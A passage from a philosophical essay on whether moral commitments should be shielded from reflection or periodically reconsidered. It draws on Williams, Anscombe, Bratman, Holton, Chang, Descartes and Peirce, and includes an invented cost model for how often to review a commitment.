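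This describes how many decent people live, but it gives no way to tell whose confidence is well placed, and indoctrination also produces confidence. Williams was aware of the problem. Moore reports that Williams considered confidence a good but not the supreme good, and thought people should resist some ways of achieving it.

### Was it ever knowledge?

Some critics find Williams's claim that reflection can destroy knowledge incoherent. If we can see that the villager knew her neighbour was chaste, they say, then it is true that the neighbour was chaste, so we know it too and reflection has not destroyed the knowledge. Williams's own 1978 book on Descartes also seems to support them. It argues that knowledge is of "what is there anyway", so whenever two people both have knowledge, some account must show how each is right about the same world. Anyone who gives that account has to stand back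 from both people's judgments, and the knowledge, it seems, must survive that reflection.

Moore argued against Williams in 1991 but later changed his mind. In 2003 he replied that we can recognize knowledge without sharing it. An anthropologist might learn enough about the village to see that the facts warrant calling the neighbour chaste, but only mention the word, as a dictionary does, and never use it herself.

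He adds an analogy with tense. In 1960, people knew something they would have expressed as "No one has ever walked on the moon". We can see that they knew it, but the same judgment would be false if we made it now, because our position in time has changed. "Before 1969, no one had walked on the moon" is not quite what they knew, because they were not thinking about 1969. On this view, reflection similarly moves people out of an ethical point of view.

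The analogy has limits, most of which Moore points out. We can still make the judgment about the moon, though falsely, whereas the villagers cannot use their concept at all. No one can return to 1960, but it is less obvious what prevents people from returning to an ethical outlook. Moore says he is much more sceptical about this part of Williams's doctrine. In *More on Williams on Ethical Knowledge and Reflection*, Moore (2024) again defends the doctrine's coherence by treating ethical knowledge as knowledge from an ethical point of view, and returns to whether the doctrine fits the book on Descartes.

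This defence is less effective against another complaint, that beliefs exposed by reflection were never knowledge. In *Whistling a Thin Tune*, Amia Srinivasan tests Williams's view on the word "slut", which describes a woman as having several sexual partners and condemns her for it. Williams has to say that a member of a patriarchal society can know that Mary is a slut. Srinivasan thinks nobody can know this, because the word's condemnation is mistaken. Williams could answer that people in such a society don't claim that Mary deserves condemnation from every point of view. Srinivasan finds this answer tortuous, particularly because Williams is willing to read a traditional society's statements about the stars as simply false.

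The example of the supposed genetic distinction has the same difficulty. If the distinction matched nothing real, that explains why nobody could go back to drawing it, but it also makes it hard to believe that drawing it ever gave anyone knowledge. Williams's claim is more plausible about concepts that didn't rest on a mistake, such as a nomadic people's detailed code of hospitality. But such codes usually disappear because people stop being nomads, and reflection has little to do with it.

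### Learning where one's values came from

Reflection may weaken a commitment even if it destroys no knowledge. Suppose the doctor learns that, a few generations ago, respectable doctors routinely hid cancer diagnoses from their patients, and that she would probably have done the same if she had trained with them. She may start to feel that her honesty is only a fashion. Srinivasan calls this "genealogical anxiety", the fear that a value's accidental origins will discredit it. She traces it to Greek thinkers of the sixth century BCE, whereas Williams treated it as a largely modern weariness. She also notes that many people who exposed a value's origins hoped to free others from that value.

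Williams agreed that history cannot vindicate our ethical outlook. To do so, it would have to give people on both sides of a change reason to see it as an improvement. He thought that physics could meet this condition, because a follower of Newton would have reason to accept Einstein. But when liberal ideas of equality replaced the hierarchies of pre-revolutionary France, the liberals did not win by argument, since the two sides did not agree on what the argument was about. Williams denied that this should trouble anyone. He held that we never chose our values from a position outside all outlooks, and that they are ours because the same history produced both them and us.

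Srinivasan replies that he judged science by an easier standard, comparing physics with its close predecessor but liberalism with a remote rival. If he had compared modern science with a magical world view, or liberals who opposed empire with the liberals who had supported it, he would have reached the opposite results.

Srinivasan describes an alternative answer from externalism, the view that a belief is justified if the person formed it in a reliable way, however things seem to her. The doctor can then say that she was lucky in her training. Doctors of an earlier generation had worse teachers. She might have shared their errors if she had been taught by them, but that doesn't show that she is wrong now. This reasoning is circular, because she relies on her values to show that her teachers were good. Srinivasan thinks such reasoning is more respectable when an outlook can also explain why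 other people don't share it. The doctor could point out that concealment suited doctors who disliked painful conversations and whose patients had no way of complaining. But Srinivasan concedes that many religious outlooks can also explain dissent in their own terms, and she doesn't fully endorse the externalist answer.

Finding a good justification for a value can be just as unsettling. Smyth, in *The inevitability of inauthenticity*, argues that to justify a disposition from outside is to justify it to an imagined person who lacks it. That person will not care that my friend deserves my loyalty, so I have to show that loyalty serves something else she values. Smyth borrows an example from Edward Craig, in which frightened people enthrone a ruler to protect them from early and violent death. When a rebellion breaks out, the ruler orders them into battle, where they face the same kind of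 death. If they are loyal only because they believe loyalty protects them, they will walk away, and the ruler can no longer protect anyone.

Smyth gives the real example of the utilitarians Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek. In a book from a major academic press, they argued that it can be right to keep some moral truths from the public, and remarked that arguably they should not have written the chapter. Smyth suspects that they published because they love philosophy, and that applying their theory wholeheartedly might have ended the project. He also uses the point against Williams, who accused moral theories of alienating people from their commitments. If any reflective person will sometimes see her commitments from outside, avoiding theory will not prevent the alienation.

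### Questions a person may refuse to open

In "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958), Elizabeth Anscombe considered someone who questions, in advance, whether to rule out having a court execute an innocent person. "I do not want to argue with him," she wrote; "he shows a corrupt mind." Her targets were English moral philosophers after Henry Sidgwick. She thought they would permit any act if its consequences were good enough. In *Anscombe on Consequentialism and Absolute Prohibitions*, Cremaschi objects that she misunderstood the history of utilitarianism.

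The words "in advance" are important because Anscombe added in a note that a person who thinks this in the actual situation is merely a normally tempted human being. A governor facing a mob may start to wonder whether one innocent death would be so terrible, which is the kind of change that Holton calls judgment shift. The person Anscombe refuses to argue with is under no such pressure, and she faults him for even counting the execution among his options while sitting in a seminar.

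*Two Cases of Moral Corruption* contrasts this with her complaint, a year earlier, that Oxford philosophy flattered the spirit of the time instead of challenging it. It takes her to be excluding the person from discussion. But "excluded from consideration" in her sentence refers to the execution, and she says of the person only that she does not want to argue with him. Brad Hooker has accused her of begging the question. She would be if she were trying to prove that such executions are always wrong, but she was explaining why she would not try. Her refusal still offers nothing to an honest student who has met a troubling example and wants to know what is wrong with it.

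Williams described a related limit on what people can do, moral incapacity. As *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams* explains, a person with a moral incapacity might well succeed in doing the thing if she tried, but given her reasons, she never will try. People can be wrong about where these limits lie. In Herman Melville's *Billy Budd*, Captain Vere concludes that military necessity requires him to have the saintly Budd executed for an unintentional killing. He learns that he cannot live with the execution only after carrying it out, and he dies saying Budd's name.

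Nigel Pleasants, in *Wittgenstein, Ethics and Basic Moral Certainty* (2008), gives a reason to think some moral questions may not really be open. He draws on *On Certainty*, the notes in which Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed G. E. Moore's claim to know that he had hands and that the earth had existed long before his birth. Wittgenstein thought that people rely on such statements whenever they test anything else, rather than treating them as hypotheses. He compared them to the hinges on which a door turns. Someone who doubted that the earth existed last year could not consistently trust any evidence about whether it did.

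Pleasants argues that the wrongness of killing innocent people who threaten nobody has a similar place in moral life. People rarely state it, and they show their certainty mostly by never thinking of doing such a thing. Philosophers' explanations of why killing is wrong, such as that it deprives the victim of a future, are less certain than the wrongness itself, and refuting them would not make people less certain that killing is wrong.

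That seems true of most people's attitude to killing their neighbours, but how far the certainty extends is much less clear. People who would never consider killing a neighbour have bombed cities, and have argued about who counts as innocent or as a threat. The fact that people live by this certainty is also not, by itself, a reason to think they are right. Wittgenstein imagined a king brought up to believe that the world began with him. He thought Moore might convert the king but could not prove him wrong in terms the king already accepted.

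### Arguments that mislead

Jeremy Fantl's *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018) defends a kind of closed-mindedness without claiming that any belief is beyond doubt. Fantl counts a person as open-minded towards an argument when she is willing to be persuaded by it if she spends time on it, finds every step compelling and can't find a flaw. He argues that she may already know the conclusion is false, in which case she knows the argument is misleading and should not be willing to let it persuade her.

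Arithmetic provides a simple example. Let a = b. Then a² = ab, and subtracting b² from both sides gives a² − b² = ab − b², or (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b). Cancelling (a − b) leaves a + b = b, so 2b = b and 2 = 1. A child who does not notice that cancelling (a − b) means dividing by zero may find every step compelling, but she still knows that 2 is not 1.

Saul Kripke raised a puzzle about reasoning of this sort. If I know something, then any evidence against it must be misleading, so it seems that I may ignore all such evidence forever. The usual answer is that new evidence can destroy my knowledge, and with it my right to ignore the evidence. Fantl accepts that counterarguments sometimes do this but denies that they always do. In particular, an amateur's failure to find the flaw in an expert's argument may be better evidence of the amateur's limits than of the conclusion's truth.

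How much the doctor should be moved by an argument she can't fault depends partly on how sure she was before she heard it. To use invented figures, suppose she is 99.9 per cent sure that it is wrong to experiment on patients without their consent. A brilliant colleague argues that doing so is sometimes a duty, and she can't fault his argument. Suppose also that he could produce an argument she couldn't fault for any true conclusion and for one false conclusion in ten. The odds in favour of her belief fall from 999:1 to about 100:1, so she should still be about 99 per cent sure. If she had started at 90 per cent, she should now be at about 47 per cent, which leaves her undecided.

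Fantl argues that engaging with an argument closed-mindedly is often wrong too, for instance when a person has to pretend to be open-minded. In some cases, then, she should not engage with it at all. However, the child with the false proof can check its conclusion by counting, whereas the doctor has to check her colleague's conclusion mainly against her own moral convictions, including the one he is attacking. Laboratory evidence that reasoning can lead people's judgments astray gives Fantl some support, but it does not show which arguments to distrust.

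### What a slaveholder could have said

A South Carolina planter in the 1830s could have used every one of these arguments. He might have said that abolitionist talk was destroying his community's knowledge of what insolence was and what made a servant faithful. If told that he believed in slavery only because he grew up with it, he could have replied with Williams that the same history had made both him and his outlook, or with the externalist that he was lucky in his upbringing. He could have refused to argue with people who treated the ruin of his society as an open question, on the grounds that they showed corrupt minds. Or he could have admitted that he saw no flaw in the abolitionists' reasoning but insisted that he knew it was misleading. From 1836 to 1844, the US House of Representatives had rules for setting aside antislavery petitions without debate.

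Fantl and the externalists can reply that the planter did not know what he claimed to know. Srinivasan stresses that externalism permits circular reasoning only to people whose outlook is reliable. The planter's was not, so he had no right to dismiss his critics. But the planter would have agreed with that rule and considered his own outlook reliable. Anyone who tries to follow the advice "be closed-minded only when you are right" has to use the convictions in question to judge whether they are right.

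The comparison also does not prove that people should be open-minded about everything. The planter's neighbour, who had doubts about slavery, could have lost them by listening open-mindedly to a clever defence of it. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn thinks hard about whether to turn in the escaped slave he is travelling with, and by every principle he knows, he should. He does the right thing because he can't bring himself to act on those principles. Any policy about reflection will lead some people astray if their starting beliefs are bad enough. But the planter's case does show that neither the strength of a conviction nor its place at the foundation of a way of life is sufficient reason to protect it.

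### Which commitments deserve protection?

Looking for commitments that nobody has ever needed to defend is not a reliable way to identify Pleasants's basic certainties. Slavery would have passed this test for most of its history, when, as Pleasants himself observes in a 2010 essay on abolition, people accepted it as a natural and inevitable part of the social world. Southern writers later produced volumes in its defence, which suggests that it was not a basic certainty even for them, but the test gives this result only because slavery had critics by then.

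It seems more useful to ask who would be harmed if the commitment is wrong. The planter's belief gave him other people's labour, so he had a strong motive to feel certain of it. Anscombe gains nothing from her prohibition, which mainly protects people who can't protect themselves. Shields's reason for trusting people who change their minds against their own interests applies equally to people who keep a commitment against their own interests. The test has an obvious weakness, because Anscombe's prohibition could also lead to deaths if a mob killed hundreds after a governor refused to execute one innocent man. In disputes such as the one over abortion, each side believes it is protecting the vulnerable, so the test doesn't justify either side in refusing to listen to the other.

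It also matters how the commitment has survived. Many Southern states made it a crime to teach slaves to read, and their courts did not let slaves testify against white people. The planter was confident partly because he did not hear from the people who knew most about slavery. That is surely one of the ways of achieving confidence that Williams thought people should resist. A commitment has a better claim to protection if it has lasted while the people it affects were free to object, though the claim is weaker if nobody could yet imagine an alternative.

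The doctor's rule against deceit does fairly well on both counts. Following it puts her through painful conversations, and her patients can tell her what they think of it. She could reasonably refuse to reconsider it when a hospital manager makes an ingenious case for telling patients whatever keeps them quiet. Refusing would be harder to justify if a dying man begged not to know, because the rule is meant to protect patients like him.

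## Stability as a need of agents who plan

People build plans on their commitments and cannot spend their lives rethinking them, so a commitment may be worth leaving alone most of the time even if it has no special claim to protection. The philosopher Michael Bratman developed this argument for ordinary intentions, such as the intention to catch a certain flight, and it needs some adjustment before it applies to moral principles.

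### Why people settle questions in advance

Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives two reasons why people form intentions about the future instead of deciding what to do as each occasion arises. First, thinking takes time, and the moment of action is often a bad time for it, so a person who decides in advance gets more use out of her reasoning. Second, she has to coordinate with other people and with her own later actions. Bratman's example is his own plan to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday. Because he has settled on it, his spouse can arrange to meet him. The plan also limits what he still has to think about. He needs a way to get to the airport, and since he is seeing an old friend in the afternoon, he can't take the afternoon limousine and only has to choose between a cab and a bus.

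These benefits would disappear if he kept reconsidering whether to fly on Sunday. Bratman therefore treats resistance to reconsideration as part of what an intention is. Donald Davidson had compared an intention to an "interim report" on what seems desirable given one's present beliefs, which suggests that an intention should lapse as soon as those beliefs turn out to be wrong. Bratman thinks this comparison overlooks the drawbacks of reconsidering.

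Suppose someone has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert, and finds at the door that the tickets cost more than she expected, though she can still afford them. If she reconsidered, she might reach the same decision and have wasted her time. Or she might rightly conclude that the concert was now the better choice, but gain less from switching than she lost by working it out and upsetting any plans she had made around the play. So it can be reasonable for her to act on an intention that she would reasonably have dropped if she had reconsidered it.

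Both drawbacks are greater for a foundational moral commitment because so many other judgments and arrangements depend on it. If the doctor reconsidered her rule against deceit, she would also have to rethink what she teaches her students, which colleagues she can work with, and what she has told particular patients to expect from her.

### Judging habits by their results

People can't work out in each case whether reconsidering is worth the effort, because that would take most of the effort of reconsidering. According to Bratman, they usually rely instead on habits of reconsidering after some changes but not others. He proposes a two-tier test. A habit is reasonable if its expected long-run effect on how well the person satisfies her rational desires is good enough. A particular failure to reconsider is then reasonable if it comes from a reasonable habit, even if reconsidering would have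 served her better on that occasion.

The results that count include how other people respond to the habit. If I know you seldom cancel lunch because something slightly better has turned up, I will go out of my way to keep our appointments too. A person can rely on herself in the same way. She has more reason to make sacrifices early in writing a book if she knows she won't reconsider the whole project after every discouraging week.

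Any test of this kind faces an objection that J. J. C. Smart raised against rule utilitarianism, which judges acts only by whether they follow rules that have good consequences. Suppose a man has made a promise to a dying person on a desert island, and breaking it would do more good than keeping it. Smart thought that if the man accepts the rule about promises only because of its good results, it is superstition to follow it when he can see that the results will be worse. Similarly, someone who values a steady habit for its results seems to have no reason to follow it when she can see that doing so will leave her worse off.

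Bratman replies that if it is obvious to a person that changing her plan would be worth it, even allowing for the time and effort of rethinking, she ought to reconsider, unless she has a special reason to distrust her own judgment. Her habits apply only in less obvious cases.

Edward McClennen would remove this limit, and his example is a version of a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin will make you ill without killing you, and you will know whether you have the money before it is time to drink. By the afternoon you have nothing to gain by drinking, so on Bratman's account you should not. But if you know at midnight that you won't drink, you can hardly intend to, and you don't get paid. McClennen's "resolute" chooser has a policy of sticking to such plans, so she can form the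 intention, and she gets the money and drinks the toxin.

Bratman accepts that someone designing an artificial agent might reasonably build in McClennen's policy. The designer only has to choose the policy with the best results, whereas a reflective person has to choose it and then, in the afternoon, find a reason to swallow the toxin. People are sometimes in the designer's position when they shape the morals of others. Teachers at a medical school can ask which habit of honesty will do the most good over thousands of careers, but it is their students who will have to act on that habit when a lie would obviously help a patient.

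### Resolutions and judgment shift

The doctor will sometimes have special reason to distrust her judgment, because temptation can change what she thinks as well as what she wants. Holton calls this judgment shift. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (Liberman, 2016) explains that Holton thinks it often happens because people foresee that they will give in. They dislike believing that they are about to do something they shouldn't, and the easiest way to avoid that discomfort is to decide that it would be fine.

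In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton describes resolutions as intentions that people form partly to defeat desires they expect to have later. Someone who intends to eat at one restaurant and switches to another is at worst fickle. Someone who resolves to work this evening and then gives in to the television is weak-willed, because she made the resolution to withstand that temptation. But keeping a resolution can also be a failing. Holton imagines someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like. If she were desperately thirsty after one day, she would be stubborn to continue.

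Holton recommends guarding a resolution by refusing to reconsider it. Once a person suspends it, even just to check it, she may give in to temptation. He compares this to taking the bolts out of a sluice to feel the force of the water. But she can't put the subject out of her mind, because someone giving up cigarettes has to notice when she is reaching for one. Holton's solution is what he calls rehearsal, in which she reminds herself of the resolution, and perhaps of her reasons for it, without reconsidering it. On the way to a bedside, the doctor might remind herself that she tells patients the truth because they are entitled to it, and put off asking whether they really are.

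Even rehearsal can backfire. In experiments by the psychologist Walter Mischel, children could have one cookie at any time by ringing a bell, or two if they waited for an adult to come in. Mischel expected reminders of the larger reward to help them wait, but children who could see either reward did far worse than those who could see neither. Some of the children who managed to wait covered their eyes, sang or made up games, and one took a nap. Holton thinks the sight of the cookies made the children reconsider. The results also fit the simpler explanation that seeing a cookie makes a child want it more.

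A resolution works by keeping a person from a conclusion she would reach if she thought about it again, and it is not obvious why that is rational. In his review of Holton's 2009 book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Ginet explains that Holton relies on a version of Bratman's test. A general habit of not reconsidering without new information is reasonable, and it covers a smoker who foresaw the craving she now feels. But the same habit seems to require drinking Kavka's toxin, since by the afternoon you have learned nothing new. Ginet suggests a way to distinguish the cases. When the smoker resolves to stop, she thinks that changing her mind later would be a mistake, so she can sensibly hope that she won't reconsider, whereas the person facing the toxin already thinks that changing her mind would be correct.

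### Can temptation reach the resolution too?

In his book, Holton analyses a resolution as a pair of intentions, one to do something and another not to let anything deflect the first. Liberman argues that the second intention is as open to temptation as the first. Other philosophers had suspected this, but she sets out the steps by which the temptation would spread. For the doctor at midnight, drawn to a comforting lie, they would go like this:

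1. The temptation makes it seem to her that she has a reason to lie.
2. She could lie absent-mindedly, or against her own intentions, but to make sense of what she was doing she would have to intend it. So she seems to have a reason to intend to lie.
3. She can't consistently intend both to lie and not to lie, and she can't sensibly drop her intention to be truthful without reconsidering it. So she seems to have a reason to reconsider.
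4. She also intends not to reconsider, and doing so anyway would be irrational in the same way as drinking a glass of wine that she intends not to drink. So she seems to have a reason to abandon that intention too.

The argument relies on the principle that an apparent reason to pursue an end is an equally strong apparent reason to take the only rational means to it. The temptation to abandon the second intention is therefore as strong as the temptation to abandon the first, and Liberman sees no general reason to expect more willpower to resist it. A third intention, not to reconsider the second, would fail in the same way.

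She proposes that a resolution combines an intention with a desire not to reconsider it. People often act against a desire without being irrational, as when someone who would like to be at the beach goes to work. The doctor could therefore reconsider without first giving up her desire not to, so step 4 no longer follows. It is less clear that the proposal protects the doctor's resolution. If it isn't irrational for her to reconsider despite her desire not to, that desire has to be strong enough to stop her. Holton had already objected to a related proposal because keeping a resolution takes effort and doesn't feel like acting on the stronger desire.

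Holton's earlier paper also suggests a reply to Liberman. Someone told not to think of the number two will fail at once, but almost anyone told not to do a long multiplication can obey, because it takes several steps and she can decline to take them. Holton finds a similar idea in Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, who accepted that evil thoughts will come but considered it a sin to dwell on them. The doctor may be able to stop partway if she has to follow Liberman's steps for the temptation to spread, but not if all the apparent reasons strike her at once. Which of these happens is a question for psychology. In any case, Liberman claims only that the second intention is unreliable, and allows that people sometimes resist by other means.

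### From plans to principles

How much of this applies to moral commitments depends on how far they resemble plans. If two friends could equally well meet at either of two cafés, choosing one makes it the right place to go. Moral realists hold that choosing a principle doesn't make it true. If patients are entitled to the truth, they are entitled to it regardless of how their doctor has planned her life. The difficulty and disruption of reconsidering can give her a reason to put off asking whether her principle is true, but they are not evidence about the answer. Even if she sensibly leaves the question alone for twenty years, she gains no reason to believe the principle except from what she learns by living by it.

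Bratman's test also measures results by the person's own rational desires. The South Carolina planter's habit of not reconsidering slavery does very well by that measure, because it saved him time, kept his plans intact and made him a dependable neighbour to other planters. Bratman notes that most of his account would fit other views of rationality. For moral commitments, the results would have to include what happens to everyone affected, and the planter's habit then fails badly. But a person needs moral views to judge those results, possibly including the one she is wondering whether to reopen.

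Ginet's way of separating the smoker from the toxin drinker permits too much here as well. If the planter foresaw that a year in Boston would turn him against slavery, he would regard that change as a mistake, just as the smoker regards giving in to a craving. By this standard he could reasonably resolve to ignore whatever he heard there. The two differ in what would cause the change. The smoker expects a craving to change her mind, while the planter expects to meet people and hear arguments. People judge badly on almost any subject when they are exhausted, frightened, or paid to reach a particular conclusion, and the doctor can know this without assuming that her rule is correct. She can therefore resolve not to reconsider the rule at midnight, and to look at it again after a holiday if it still seems wrong.

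People can also be tempted to keep a commitment. A resolution not to reconsider would then protect a judgment that temptation had already corrupted. Someone who profits from a principle, as the planter did, therefore has special reason to distrust her feeling that it obviously needs no review.

### How long to wait between reviews

A simple model, invented for this report, illustrates how the losses from reviewing and from not reviewing might balance. Suppose that each review of a commitment causes a loss of c, that errors arise at a rate of r a year, and that each error causes a loss of L a year until the next review, which always corrects it. Errors might arise because circumstances change or because the person's understanding of her principle drifts.

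If she reviews the commitment every T years, the reviews cost her c/T a year. An error is equally likely to arise at any point between two reviews, so it lasts T/2 years on average, and errors cost her rLT/2 a year. The total yearly cost is

c/T + rLT/2

This is lowest when the two parts are equal, which happens at T = √(2c/(rL)).

Suppose a review causes as much loss as living with an error for a year (c = 1, L = 1), and errors arise about once a century (r = 0.01). The best interval between reviews is then √200, or about 14 years. If each review also carries an expected loss of 1 from wrongly dropping a sound commitment, such as a 5 per cent chance of losing 20, the total expected loss per review is 2, and the best interval rises to √400, or 20 years.

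| Years between reviews | Yearly cost if a review costs 1 | Yearly cost if it also carries an expected loss of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.005 | 2.005 |
| 5 | 0.225 | 0.425 |
| 14 | 0.141 | 0.213 |
| 20 | 0.150 | 0.200 |
| 40 | 0.225 | 0.250 |

The exact interval between reviews matters less than one might expect. In the simpler case, reviewing every five years leads to the same loss as reviewing every forty, about 60 per cent more than under the best schedule. Reviewing every year leads to seven times the loss of the best schedule.

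The risk of a bad revision can matter more than the time a review takes. If the doctor could review her principle in a tenth of the time, the best interval in the simpler case would fall from 14 years to about four and a half. But when the risk of wrongly dropping a sound commitment is included and stays the same, the interval would fall only from 20 years to about 15. To justify frequent reviews, she would have to make fewer such mistakes as well as work faster.

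The best interval depends heavily on the numbers chosen. L might be a hundred times larger for a commitment like the planter's, which ruins other people's lives if it is wrong. The best interval in the simpler case would then be under a year and a half. The model also leaves out the benefit Bratman stressed, that other people can rely on someone who seldom reconsiders.

It also assumes that the commitment was sound to begin with. At 1 per cent a year, a commitment builds up about a 10 per cent chance of error in ten years. Someone who already thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that her principle is mistaken is therefore in the same position as someone ten years past her last review. In the simpler case, she should first review it after about four years instead of fourteen. If she put the chance above 14 per cent, as Evan Williams's argument might lead her to do for the morality she grew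 up with, she should review it now.

Complaints can also prompt a review, in place of a fixed schedule. Suppose that every error produced a complaint a year after it arose, and that false alarms came once in fifty years. Reviewing only after complaints would then result in a loss of about 0.04 a year, less than a third of the loss under the best fixed schedule. But this works only if the people the commitment affects are free to object, as the doctor's patients are. If they aren't, as with the people the planter enslaved, reviewing on fixed dates is safer.

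### Is stability overrated?

Some philosophers doubt that people need lasting commitments. One is Cheshire Calhoun, whose definition of commitment requires a readiness to protect it. According to Chang's *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013), Calhoun argued in 2009 that commitments are not necessary for a well-lived life, and Nancy Schauber argued in 1995 that they are not necessary for integrity. Chang takes both to be discussing commitments that resemble promises, and is inclined to agree about those. She suspects that a more private kind, such as an inward resolve that someone is "the one", matters more to integrity and a good life, but she doesn't argue for this.

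If Calhoun is right, people who take life as it comes aren't mistaken about what is good for them. But the doctor's patients rely on her honesty whether or not being honest makes her life better. So even if people are free to live without long-term projects, they may not be free to treat others according to whatever principle they hold this month.

*Contract and the Problem of Fickle People* (Bagchi 2018, *Wake Forest Law Review*) goes further and counts moral discontinuity as a valuable feature of persons. Bagchi is replying to Dori Kimel, who defended promises partly by associating changes of mind with spontaneity and the more trivial parts of life. She points out that people also change their deepest values, and do so because they are still thinking. Someone who only ever acted on values she had adopted years ago would be following a former self's idea of a good life instead of continuing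 to form her own. And because nobody has complete information or reasons perfectly, people should expect some of their present values to be wrong. Bagchi even suspects that people whose values seem to fit together perfectly have failed to take in new evidence or don't know themselves very well.

Bagchi does see some value in constancy. She compares a person to a democracy, which needs a constitution stable enough for long projects but also has to answer to what its people value now. Individuals strike this balance differently, some calling it stability to stay the same and others calling it growth to change, and she thinks that within some range neither side is mistaken. She concludes that a liberal state should not enforce promises for their own sake, so she approves of the rule that people who break contracts usually have to pay damages instead of doing what they agreed to do.

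She limits discontinuity in ways that matter a good deal for morality. People have some duties whatever they currently think of those duties, she says, and they may not renounce commitments to others if doing so would harm those others. Her argument therefore applies better to careers, friendships and ideals of life than to a rule against deceiving patients. It is harder to tell how well it applies to foundational moral commitments, because they partly determine what a person counts as a harm.

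The argument from human error also supports less change than it seems to. Bagchi says that if right reasons were simply out there to discover (a view she does not hold), looking for them would be like measuring a table with crude tools that give a slightly different length each time. Such variation is a good reason to measure repeatedly, but not to replace each result with the next. Someone who has measured the table nineteen times should average her results, so a twentieth measurement would move her estimate by only a twentieth of the difference between the new result and her previous average. If moral reflection works like this, a person should reconsider often but revise by less and less, unless she learns something that makes her earlier attempts worthless.

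### Commitments that create reasons

Chang argues that commitments can create reasons for action, which is a reason to value them that does not depend on saving time or coordinating plans. Suppose Harry is in hospital and you notice that his bedpan needs emptying. You may think of this as the nurses' job if you have been seeing him casually, but if you have committed yourself to him, that commitment can give you a special reason to empty it yourself.

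Chang thinks you create this new reason by willing Harry's interests to be reasons for you, much as you can give a word a new meaning by stipulating it. She argues that neither a belief nor an intention could explain the reason. You can decide to commit to Harry, but you can't decide to believe that he or your relationship has special value. And intending to do something doesn't give you a reason to do it, since a person who intends to cut off her thumb still has no reason to.

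This power has limits. Some reasons, such as the reason not to cause unnecessary suffering, do not depend on anyone's will, and Chang calls these "given". A commitment can create a further reason only where the given reasons run out, either because they favour neither option or because it is indeterminate how strongly they favour one. It can never reverse what they favour. If a cancer researcher is close to a vaccine and donating a kidney to Harry would ruin her chance of finding it, she may have most reason to keep the kidney. Committing to Harry would weaken the case for keeping it, but she should still keep it. Similarly, a Mafioso can't make it right to shoot his rival in the kneecaps by committing to it.

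Chang writes about people and projects, and these limits suggest that her view applies to only part of morality. If there is decisive reason not to deceive patients, deceit is wrong regardless of the doctor's commitment, and if there were decisive reason to deceive some of them, her commitment could not make honesty right. But given reasons often don't settle how to live by a principle. A utilitarian may find that they favour neither a career in malaria research nor one in animal welfare. If he committed himself to malaria research, he would gain a reason to continue with it even while the other career still looked just as good.

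This is less clearly an argument for staying committed. Chang holds that a person can withdraw a commitment by an act of will, and a utilitarian who moved to animal welfare could create new reasons there to replace the ones he had lost. On her account, leaving has drawbacks partly because the original reasons for committing may still hold, and partly because of what has happened since. Harry has come to expect your help, and you may owe him something even after you withdraw your commitment to him. Similarly, if the doctor gave up her rule, a patient who had asked her last year to hide nothing from him would still expect her to be open about his results.

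## Acting firmly while belief stays open

Most arguments for revision concern belief, while most arguments for stability concern conduct, because plans and other people depend on what a person does. A person might therefore get the benefits of both by acting on a fixed code while still asking whether it is right. René Descartes, Charles Sanders Peirce and R. M. Hare each proposed a way to do this. A newer approach lets doubts affect conduct immediately, but only as much as the person's confidence and the stakes justify.

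### Descartes's temporary house

Descartes, in *A Discourse on Method* (1637), describes how he set out to get rid of every opinion he had reason to doubt. He compares this to pulling down one's house in order to rebuild it, which requires somewhere else to live in the meantime. His temporary house was a provisional moral code of "three or four maxims":

- to obey the laws and customs of his country, keep the religion he grew up in, and otherwise follow the most moderate opinions of the most judicious people around him;
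- to act as firmly as he could, following even doubtful opinions steadily once he had adopted them;
- to change his desires rather than the order of the world;
- to spend his life cultivating his reason, which he chose after reviewing other occupations.

Descartes explains the second maxim with the example of travellers lost in a forest. They should walk as straight as they can in one direction, even if they chose it by chance, rather than wander from side to side or stay put. They will at least end up somewhere better than the middle of a forest. If the edge is ten miles away in every direction, a traveller who walks straight reaches it after ten miles, while one who picks a new direction at random after every mile will need about a hundred miles on average.

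People often have to act without delay, so a person who can't find out what is true should act on the view that seems most probable. If no view seems more probable than the others, she should still pick one. Once she has chosen, Descartes treats the choice for practical purposes as "no longer dubious, but manifestly true and certain". His certainty is about the reason for choosing, so it isn't self-deception. Lost travellers, for example, can be sure that they should keep to one direction without being sure that it is the shortest way out.

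Descartes left himself free to change his mind. He counted promises that limit one's freedom among the extremes to avoid, though he approved of laws that allow vows and contracts. He expected his judgment to improve, and thought it would be a serious offence against good sense to bind himself to keep calling something good after he had stopped believing it was. He also says that he could not have been content with other people's opinions for a moment if he had not intended to examine them himself when he was ready.

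After losing her faith, the doctor could follow this advice by continuing to tell patients the truth for as long as it took to work out why she should, without inventing a reason. But the forest example makes the problem look easier than it is, because every way out is about equally good and the travellers learn nothing as they walk. If they heard a church bell, they should turn towards it. Descartes advises only against turning "for slight reasons", and it is hard to tell which reasons are slight while examining all of one's opinions.

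A worse problem with the first maxim is that it can let a wrong continue during the inquiry. A South Carolina planter who followed the moderate opinions of his most respected neighbours would have kept his slaves while he looked into slavery. Descartes spent the nine years after adopting his code travelling and rooting out his errors, and anyone wronged by such a code could have to wait that long for it to change. He also exempted the truths of his religion from the start, so he never doubted any morality he drew from them.

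### Peirce's conservatism

Descartes meant his code to be temporary, while Peirce thought that philosophy should have almost no effect on conduct for the foreseeable future. Peirce made this argument in "Philosophy and the Conduct of Life", given on 10 February 1898 as the first in a series of lectures arranged by his friend William James. In *Peirce and the Conduct of Life*, Atkins reads the lecture as a veiled criticism of James, who wanted people to live by their ethical and religious theories so that the theories could compete for followers. Atkins gives the example of a man who accepts act-utilitarianism and could extend his sick mother's life, although the same resources would do more good elsewhere. On James's view he ought not to extend her life, whereas on Peirce's view the theory should have little influence on his decision and he would not be to blame for ignoring it.

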